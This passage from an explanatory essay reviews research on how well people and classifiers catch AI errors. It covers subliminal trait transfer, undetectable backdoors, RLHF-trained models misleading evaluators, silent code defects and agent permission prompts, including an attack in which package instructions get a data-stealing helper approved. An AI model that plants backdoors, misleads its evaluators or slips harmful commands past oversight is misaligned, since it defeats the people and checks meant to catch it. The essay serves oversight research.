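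A short calculation helps to explain this. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and let Δ now stand for the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how outputs on the training data respond to small changes in the weights, so that the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student learns by reducing its squared error, its first training step changes its weights by a positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The inner product of the two changes is then a positive multiple of

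Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

so the student moves towards the teacher unless *J*Δ is exactly zero, whatever the data are about. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version. It covers one small step from a shared starting point, whereas real training takes many steps. In their experiments, traits passed reliably only between models with the same or closely matched starting points.

It is not yet clear how general the effect is. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) found a strong effect in which a student of a cat-loving teacher chose "cat" in 91.1% of answers, compared with 3.1% for the original model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models when a prompt gave the teacher its preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a model through a small number of added weights.

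Reading the data therefore isn't enough to verify it. Cloud and colleagues recommend recording where models and training data come from, which would let a developer avoid training a model on the output of a closely related model with known faults. These records are less useful if nobody has noticed the teacher model's faults. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) also describes a variant, logit-linear selection, that such records may miss because it transfers a bias without generating new data.

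### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Tools, like human readers, may fail to detect what a model's weights contain. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it has set aside, and the model performs well. But the company has built in a backdoor. With a secret key, it can make the model approve any application by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested.

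Their first theorem applies to any training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model behaves like the original unless its input contains a valid signature, so a tester would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the two differ. Studying the weights doesn't make forgery easier, but it might reveal that the model contains a signature check, which would be suspicious in itself.

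The second theorem removes that clue, but only for certain simple networks. In its main example, the training procedure sets the weights of a single hidden layer at random and never adjusts them. The dishonest company follows this procedure exactly, on the right data, but uses random numbers with a secret pattern. Distinguishing these from truly random numbers is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same problems. If they are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even with full access to the weights and training data.

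Today's language models have many layers, and developers train all of them, so the second theorem doesn't directly apply. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Still, if the assumptions hold, no efficient test can distinguish backdoored models from clean ones in general.

An overseer can instead try to prevent or disable backdoors without detecting them. The bank could supply the random numbers used in training and demand a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure. This works if the bank is only renting computers, but not if it also relies on the company to design the training. Training the finished model further may not help, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build networks that such training leaves unchanged. Adding random noise to each application can disable a backdoor that depends on very small changes to the application, but the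 bank has to know roughly how small they are, and more noise makes the model less accurate.

Defenders are better off when an attacker can only tamper with the labels in the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a defender with full access to the model can then reconstruct the rule that sets off the backdoor. The attacker's training procedure learned that rule from labelled examples, so the defender can recover it by running the same procedure on a similar set. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. However, the defender needs up to as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including inputs that set off the backdoor, which may be very hard to find if the trigger is rare. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker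 who can write to the weights directly or choose the random numbers.

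## Experiments on written text

Anyone who knows the language can read an AI's prose, unlike a model's weights, but checking the prose takes more than reading it. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on automatic fact-checking, which commonly has three steps: pick out the claims in a text, find evidence about each one, and decide whether the evidence supports it. A person checking prose has to do the same. She also has to notice what the text leaves out, and going through its claims one by one doesn't help with that.

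### Checking one paragraph

Suppose the traveller's agent adds some history to her itinerary:

> The great Lisbon earthquake struck on the morning of 1 November 1755. King João V survived because he had left the city after an early mass. According to Voltaire's *Candide*, fires burned in the ruins for about five days.

The paragraph gets the date right but names the wrong king, since João V died in 1750 and his son José I was on the throne. *Candide* is a real book that describes the earthquake and mentions flames in the streets, but it doesn't give the length of the fire. The paragraph also leaves out the tsunami, which killed many people who had fled to the waterfront.

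A careful reader with no sources and no knowledge of Portuguese history couldn't catch any of these faults. She might wonder why anyone would cite a satirical novel for the length of a fire, but she couldn't confirm that anything was wrong. She could catch other kinds of error just by reading, such as a fire that starts on 1 November, burns for five days and goes out on the 3rd.

She could check the date and the king in about a minute with a search engine. The citation would take longer. Citations usually point to a whole work rather than the passage that supports the claim (*SemanticCite*, 2025), so she would have to go through the book to confirm that the five days aren't in it. To learn of the tsunami, she would have to compare the text with another account of the earthquake.

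In a longer text, readers also have to choose which claims to check. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) gave 22 people a set of checking tools and watched them fact-check data-driven articles. Each person reached between 4 and 11 verdicts, about six on average, and in 11% of these verdicts they called the claim unverifiable. The two people who reached only four verdicts looked only at claims that the software had marked for them. As with the conference schedule, a few random checks would probably miss a single false claim in a long report. Readers instead pick the claims that look doubtful, which helps only if the false claim is among them.

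### Training on human approval

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. If people approve of convincing wrong answers, this process rewards the model for giving them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens. In the reading task, 35 native English speakers saw a long passage, a question about it with two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned twice as much if they were correct. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could run it on their own tests. The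 researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and compared the models' answers before and after RLHF.

They trained the reading model in two ways, once on ratings of similar arguments and once on general ratings of chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests. The catch rates here cover the questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

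| Task and source of reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Catch rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 59.0%, 34.9% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 40.8%, 48.2% | 53.3%, 29.8% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 70.4%, 52.1% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their answers more often. With the first reading model, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Evaluators had not reduced their effort, since they used the full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests. In one case, its program fooled the evaluator despite passing only 26.8% of the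 full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

Lack of time was probably a large part of the problem in the reading task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, very roughly 3,800 words, which would take about 16 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The evaluators could search for a relevant paragraph, but they mostly had to rely on the model's description of the rest.

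*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, has since cast doubt on the study's main claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. They examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story. The trained model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and could increase its reward only by making its answers sound more convincing.

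Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with general chatbot ratings, using a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the stories again, accuracy fell back close to chance, but the newer model still didn't show the original's pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy. They didn't repeat the experiment with human evaluators or rerun the programming task, but they found that the training had also cut off about 30% of the programming problems.

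*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argued that many companies also shorten their training texts, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitated human raters, who don't have time to check long documents. The second point is reasonable, but a rater who can skim a story still knows more than one who has never seen it. The critics accept that rewarding approval gives a model some incentive to mislead.

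So the experiment is now weak evidence about what ordinary training does to models, but it is better evidence about people, because the faults in the training don't change how the evaluators responded to the answers. Even before RLHF, they approved 41–47% of the wrong answers in the reading task, and afterwards they approved 65–70%. The models were small ones from 2023, and today's models can probably argue for a wrong answer more skilfully.

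### Passages, explanations and citations

If readers can't read the whole source, a developer can show them part of it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of helping people check an AI's answers. The AI had extracted five facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, from each of three news articles about threatened animals. The researchers replaced some of its answers with plausible wrong ones, so that 30% of the answers shown were wrong. For example, one article reported that leaving out carrion for predators cut attacks on nests from 53% to 22%. The wrong answer was that breeding success rose 35% and predator sightings fell 70%.

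One group of participants checked the answers using the full article, a second used the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, and a third used an AI's explanation of why each answer was right. People who read the paragraphs took less time than those with the full article and were about as accurate. People who read the explanations also saved time but were less likely to detect errors. Some preliminary evidence indicated that overreliance on explanations was worse for complex answers, and Irons and colleagues suggest that people checking such answers may do better with the whole article.

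This was an unfair test of the explanations, because the researchers had told the AI to justify every answer, even the wrong ones. The AI sometimes objected anyway. The result shows the danger of an AI explainer that argues for one side, and an AI that looks for errors may well be more useful.

The retrieved paragraphs were unlikely to include important information that the answer had left out, because the search program looked for text that resembled the answer. Irons and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who worked from excerpts were faster but missed more key information. This fits the theoretical prediction that omissions are harder to catch than false statements.

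Citations can make a text look more reliable than it is, though they may also help readers find the evidence. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) showed people statements that a chatbot had made about a dataset, some with citations, some with the underlying code and some with neither. The researchers had planted errors in four of the statements. In some, the code gave the right result but the statement misdescribed it, and in others the analysis had skipped a step such as a filter. The researchers expected citations to make wrong statements seem less accurate by exposing the mismatch, but statements tended to seem more accurate when they came with citations. Greater trust is useful when a statement is correct, but readers who trust all statements more will catch fewer errors.

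*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which people tended to trust AI answers with references, even if the references were fabricated or irrelevant. Their trust usually fell once they looked the references up. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 13.8% of researchers said they often copy a reference from the internet without checking it, which may help explain how non-existent works end up in published bibliographies.

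### When the reader is an expert

Experts can compare a text with what they already know, so they should do better than the evaluators in these studies. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in their own fields, all from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the papers' official reviewers and others from agents running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists spent 469 hours on the task, or several minutes per criticism.

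They judged 82–86% of the AI criticisms correct, depending on the model, compared with 92% of those from the human reviewer they rated best on each paper and 79% of those from the one they rated worst.

Some of the wrong criticisms were easy to refute. A claim that something is missing can be refuted by finding it. When one AI reviewer complained that a paper on air pollution in China hadn't corrected for a known bias in climate models, the expert pointed to the lines that described the correction. Other verdicts needed knowledge that a layperson couldn't have got from the paper, however carefully they read it. An AI reviewer said that a particle physics paper didn't give enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. This was true, but the expert knew that CERN keeps such details internal and doesn't expect authors to publish them.

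Experts also skip checks that they are able to make. GPT-5.2 compared the equations in one physics paper with the authors' code and found the description of the method ambiguous. The expert was impressed and said they don't regularly inspect code because it would take too much time. Reviewers also notice different things. Only about a quarter of an official reviewer's criticisms matched a criticism in another official review of the same paper. Of the AI criticisms, 26% were ones that no official reviewer had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct.

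The study has no answer key, so its figures are only as good as the scientists' judgment. A second expert independently judged 340 of the AI criticisms and agreed with the first on whether they were correct 87.6% of the time. That sounds high, but two people who call nearly everything correct will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

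Kim and colleagues report a kappa of 0.47 for these criticisms, which implies a chance agreement of about 77%. If both experts used the label "incorrect" equally often, each applied it to about 13.5% of the criticisms, but both applied it to only 7.3%. So when one expert called an AI criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about 54% of the time. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided ratings and is 0.84 here. But the 54% matters more to an overseer who wants to know whether a particular criticism is wrong.

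Agreement should be better on questions with a single right answer, but the experts' own answers can be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, who also supplied the solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. At first, the researchers thought GPT-6 Astra had got several of them wrong. When they consulted the physicists, the physicists' solutions to these problems turned out to contain subtle errors, and after the corrections the model's answer was right in every case. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

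Suppose an expert's solutions are wrong 6% of the time and the agent's 2% of the time, independently. When exactly one of them is wrong, it is the expert about three times out of four. A disagreement is still a good reason to look again, but an overseer who rejects every answer that differs from her own will mostly reject correct ones. The check also takes her a day, because solving the problem again takes as long as solving it the first time.

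Comparing answers also can't reveal an error that both sides made. Chandra and colleagues say that some of their experts used AI tools to solve the problems, so shared errors are possible. However, two solvers are unlikely to reach the same wrong number by chance.

Automatic marking can produce even more false alarms. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of 100 questions from PHYBench, a physics benchmark. The marking program still rejected the model's answers to 56 of them after up to five attempts. The experts attributed 40 of these rejections to errors by the marking program, 13 to faults in the benchmark, and three to mistakes by the model.

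### Readers whom nobody has warned

In all these experiments, people knew that their job was to judge whether something was correct. Some also saw far more errors than most users of a good chatbot would. If readers resemble the students who sorted blood cells for Epping and colleagues, they will miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Someone who asks a chatbot a question at work also has other things to do, and may not think to check the answer.

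Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. In their own survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, 68% of those who used chatbots said they had come across false answers. More than half of this group had recognised them by the poor quality of the content, but people can't recognise a well-written false answer that way. Another 14% of users weren't sure whether they had ever received a false answer. One of them said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

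Some people say they check more when more is at stake. One participant reported trusting a chatbot completely when a mistake wouldn't matter and 70–80% when the answer had to be right. This is sensible if people can tell in advance which answers matter, but a survey can't measure how many errors they miss. To measure how many errors people catch when they haven't been warned, researchers would have to plant errors in their ordinary work, which is hard to justify when the work is a legal brief or a patient's notes.

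## Experiments on code

Code looks like the easiest output to check, because a program has an exact meaning and anyone can run it to see what it does. Programmers also write tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. If an agent changes an existing program, a reviewer can compare the old and new versions line by line.

Running a program soon exposes errors that crash it or produce obvious nonsense. It doesn't expose wrong results on inputs that nobody tries, and it is a poor way to check whether the code is secure or easy to maintain. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, who found syntax errors (mistakes in the grammar of the code) among the easiest to fix. They found misunderstood requests, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases (unusual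 but legitimate inputs, such as an empty list) hard to diagnose.

### A function that passes its tests

Suppose a gym asks an agent for a function that merges overlapping classes in the same room into one block of time. The request adds that back-to-back classes must stay separate. The agent writes this in Python:

```python
def merge_classes(classes):
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(classes):
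        if merged and start <= merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1][1] = max(merged[-1][1], end)
        else:
            merged.append([start, end])
    return merged
```

The gym has two tests. In one, the classes run from 9 to 11 and from 10 to 12, and the function correctly returns a single block from 9 to 12. In the other, they run from 9 to 10 and from 11 to 12, and the function correctly keeps them separate. Together the two tests run every line. But if the classes run from 9 to 10 and from 10 to 11, the function merges them, which violates the gym's requirement. The fault is the `<=` in the fourth line, which should be `<`.

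Rerunning the gym's tests won't reveal the problem, but a reviewer who tries two back-to-back classes will see it at once.

### How often people notice silent defects

This function simplifies a task from an experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a silent defect in two, and visibly failed the provided checks in the other two, where a comment pointed out the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

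Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. The catch rate varied from 8% to 75% by task, so the average depends as much on the choice of defects as on the participants.

| Task | Silent defect | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Merges back-to-back classes too | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Leaves members out of every class after their first | 3 of 12 |
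| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading listed instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags, ignoring capitals | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | 6 of 12 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |

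Beginners caught 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. These figures are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

Participants' confidence did little to show which solutions were wrong. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect and gave a confidence rating, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught the defect.

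They also spent longer on the tasks where they caught the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 on the others. Careful checking probably explains some of the difference, but some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect and testing the fix. They also spent a larger share of the time on these tasks not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A log of clicks and keystrokes is therefore a poor measure of how well someone is overseeing an agent.

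In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed a defect, they had done more than run the required checks. But their extra checks were often too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. Even a sensible test could miss the defect. In the billing task, testing a cancelled charge revealed nothing, whereas testing a charge and an equal refund would have shown that they didn't add up to zero.

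Participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 cases. They recognised the defect in 30 of these and fixed it in 26, and they fixed two more defects by reading and editing the code. In 34 of the 43 misses, they never produced revealing evidence. This fits the theoretical prediction that people can confirm a defect far more easily than find one, although people who think of the right test may also be better at interpreting its result.

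A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. One success may be enough to restore people's trust in the agent. But the 9.1% comes from only six people, and one more catch would have doubled it. Overall, participants caught about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence for renewed attention suggestive.

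Feedback may have had a larger effect. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done, and the catch rate rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second. One participant said, "That made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may also have helped. The first-round figure is probably the better guide to how often people catch defects they have no particular reason to suspect.

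### Checking a description of the code instead

If reading code is hard, a reviewer could instead check a short formal statement of what the code should do. Programmers call such a statement an assertion. It is a line that raises an error if a condition doesn't hold, for instance if a list isn't sorted. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with AI-written assertions about the functions' results. The programmers had to judge whether the assertions were correct, and could assume that the functions were.

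The programmers caught 49% of the incorrect assertions and wrongly rejected 26% of the correct ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds. If one assertion in ten were wrong and these rates stayed the same, about 17% of the programmers' rejections would be justified.

Plain-English explanations of the assertions gave no overall benefit. Programmers judged assertions less accurately with poor explanations than with good ones, and poor explanations made them more confident than having no explanation did. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models probably write fewer incorrect assertions, but that doesn't make the remaining errors easier to spot.

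### Security flaws

Ordinary tests are especially bad at revealing security flaws, because a program can do everything its users want and still let an attacker in. Before AI agents wrote much code, researchers had already measured how well people find such flaws. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them developers, to review a change to a program for managing employees' holidays. One version contained SQL injection, a well-known flaw in which a program puts a user's text directly into a database command, so the user can add commands of their own. Of the 80 people who saw this version, 52 (65%) found the flaw. The other version accepted negative numbers that a user could exploit, and only 14 of 66 people (21%) noticed this flaw.

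The researchers then warned everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was. Another 20 people found theirs, but 60 still didn't.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to review a code change with two flaws: an error message that exposed sensitive data, and an outdated method of protecting passwords. Of the 33 reviewers given no special instructions, one found the first flaw and seven found the second. Of the 41 told to focus on security, 19 found the first and 25 found the second. Many reviewers can evidently find flaws they don't normally look for. The one uninstructed reviewer who noticed the error message worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about this kind of mistake.

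Adding a security checklist, even one tailored to the two flaws, didn't help reviewers any further. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), early automated reviewers also didn't help developers find more of the planted problems than they found alone.

There is less evidence on AI-written code, but it supports the same conclusion. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 coding sessions in which only two participants caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that a function for updating profiles took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. An honest user trying out the function would have seen nothing wrong. The other participant asked the AI whether there were any more security concerns.

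### Professional reviewers and AI labels

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61.1% of 239 practitioners said they require more evidence before approving AI-written changes. Experiments give less reason to think that a label alone changes reviewers' verdicts. The same paper describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment, reviewers took longer over code labelled as AI-written but gave it the same scrutiny.

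The largest of these experiments involved 447 software engineers at Microsoft, most of whom reviewed code at least a few times a week. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, gave each engineer four pieces of code and randomly varied whether the author was said to have used AI and whether the author was described as junior or senior. The AI label had no detectable effect on the engineers' ratings, but they rated the same code as better, more readable and more secure when it was attributed to a senior engineer.

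Butler and colleagues don't report how many bugs the engineers found. Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but some engineers left no comments even on these, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment. The effect of seniority is also a concern for overseeing agents, because reviewers may come to give an agent with a good record the same benefit of the doubt, though this experiment didn't test that.

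### Passing tests and being good enough to accept

Maintainers of established software projects decide which changes to accept, and they expect more than passing tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes. The changes addressed problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software, and 265 of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

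In a METR study, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed automated tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. METR divided acceptance rates by 68%, because the maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had already merged. An acceptance rate of 34% therefore counts as 50%. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, some broke other code and some didn't properly fix the problem.

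The 68% shows that maintainers don't apply a consistent standard, so not every rejection means they caught an error. The comparison also put the agents at a disadvantage, because they had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old, and current models may well do better.

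Developers can close part of the gap by testing more of their requirements. Each task in *SWE-Gate* (2026) comes with an ordinary test, a stated engineering requirement and a second test for that requirement. It also includes an example fix that passes the first test but fails the second, much as the gym's function would fail a test with back-to-back classes. Such testing works only for requirements that someone has thought of and can express as a test.

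Tests can accept incorrect code and reject correct code. *What's in a Benchmark* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified in which, on average, 7.8% of the changes that passed were incorrect. OpenAI explains that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so a different but equally valid solution may fail.

Checking the tests takes a lot of skilled work. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 tasks with suspected faults, about two hours each. They set aside 73 because of problems with the tests or the software around them, and in 32 of these the tests were insufficient.

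### From short exercises to large codebases

Professional teams would probably catch more than the 39% of silent defects that the participants caught. Professionals usually know their own code and its requirements better than the participants knew the gym's. They can also use automated checking tools, ask a colleague for a second opinion and send a change back with questions.

Other differences make reviewers' job harder. The function above has eight lines, while a change to a large program can have hundreds and may cause a fault in a file that the reviewer never opens. Defects are also likely to be much rarer than in the experiment, where a third of the tasks contained a silent defect. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

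How people failed is more likely to carry over to other settings than how often they failed. Participants ran checks that couldn't have revealed the defect and then felt confident in the result. Professional experience doesn't remove this problem, since most participants in both security experiments had at least three years of it and many still missed flaws they weren't looking for.

Company records show little sign so far that AI-written changes need more repairs than others. At the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to make a bug fix within a week of an AI-labelled change than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to add a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. The study calls this result suggestive because it couldn't link each fix to the change that made it necessary.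 It also counted only fixes made by the same developer within two weeks, and a silent defect can go unnoticed for much longer.

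## Experiments on approving single tool calls

A tool call may take effect as soon as someone approves it, whereas a reviewer can run more tests before accepting a piece of code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products and found that 15 ask users to approve individual actions while the agent works.

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to install a project. The model writes a tool call containing a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), such as `python3 setup.py`. The harness, the program that carries out the model's tool calls, checks the command against the programmer's rules. If no rule allows or blocks the command, the harness pauses and displays a permission prompt with the command and options such as "Allow once", "Always allow" and "Deny". If the programmer allows the command, the harness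 runs it and returns the result to the model, which picks its next step.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that Claude Code in manual mode asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, but not before reading files in the project folder. New sessions now usually start in auto mode, where a classifier, rather than the user, reviews actions.

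Clicking "Always allow" can permit far more than the action on the screen. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, point out that for an email tool it can permit every later email, to any recipient and with any attachment. In their user study, 13 of the 16 people said they use the option just to get rid of prompts.

### The gap between a command and its effect

The command `python3 setup.py` runs whatever the file `setup.py` contains. The file might install the project or send the programmer's passwords to a stranger, and the approval prompt would look the same either way. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which analyzes 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 31 of the reports, they blame prompts that didn't tell users what a command would do. The collection contains only problems that someone reported,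 so it can't show how often prompts mislead people.

A command can sometimes run harmful code from a file it doesn't name. For example, `cargo build` turns a project's source code into a program, but it can also run code from any outside package the project uses. A malicious package could copy the programmer's login keys during the build.

Long commands have a different problem. Zhong and colleagues describe a user who asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a small script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched the file for both words. It also included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file the agent has access to.

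A call with clear fields, such as a payment that states the recipient and the amount, is much easier to compare with the request. However, the fields may not show the call's full effect. For example, the name of an email attachment doesn't show what is in it.

*Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* (Scale X) introduced a browser game in which players have 60 seconds to approve or deny a coding agent's commands. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed more than 409,000 decisions from over 40,000 plays. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them, even though players knew to look for them.

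Players missed only 11.7% of blatantly destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer. They missed 35% of commands that went beyond the task, such as one that opens a file of stored passwords. The text of a command like this shows its effect only to someone who knows what the file contains.

Players did worst on `npm run analyze`, which runs a script that the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, the script sent data to an outside server, and players approved the command 64.7% of the time. They missed 52.5% of attacks across three commands of this kind, compared with 28.4% of other attacks that stole data or ran hostile code. The game printed the script's contents just above the prompt, so many players must not have read or understood them. The 60-second time limit gave players little reason to read closely.

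Players also blocked safe commands that looked dangerous. They rejected `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time, although it only deletes files that the next build recreates. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one safe command in five.

### One dangerous command per tester

The players were looking for threats, which people at work usually aren't. For the experiment mentioned in the introduction, Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers through a research company. The testers believed they were taking part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

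The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers rejected only 6 that the classifier allowed. It follows that both caught 137 and neither caught 110. If the testers had reviewed only what the classifier allowed, with the same results, the number of commands caught would have risen only from 937 to 943. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, though six catches are too few to be sure.

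The 13.6% may not apply directly to ordinary work, because the testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk. Some may have read the command and reasonably decided that it couldn't hurt anyone. People guarding their own company's database would probably look harder. Even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss most of them.

Anthropic was also testing a replacement for its own prompts, and it published the results in the announcement that made the replacement the default. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how clear the danger was. It also doesn't give false alarm rates for this experiment, though the classifier's was probably low. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier figures from Anthropic, in which the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of safe actions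 in real use and missed 17% of dangerous ones.

The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. But Willison (2026) notes that the classifier still missed 11%, and describes an attack he doubts any version could stop. In this attack, a package's instructions tell the agent to download some files with a helper program before running the tests, and the helper steals the user's data. The command looks as routine as `python3 setup.py`. In a design Anthropic has described, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not what the tools return, so it may have no more information about the helper than the user does.

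### Why attention declines

Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed about the same.

Studies of computer warnings found similar effects before AI agents existed. *Harder to Ignore?*, by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, describes a 2013 experiment much like Anthropic's, in which people responded to the same pop-up repeatedly until the researchers changed some of its text to see who would notice. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) summarises brain-imaging research on repeated warnings. Activity in the brain's visual processing centre fell the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with each repetition. Attention recovered after a period without warnings.

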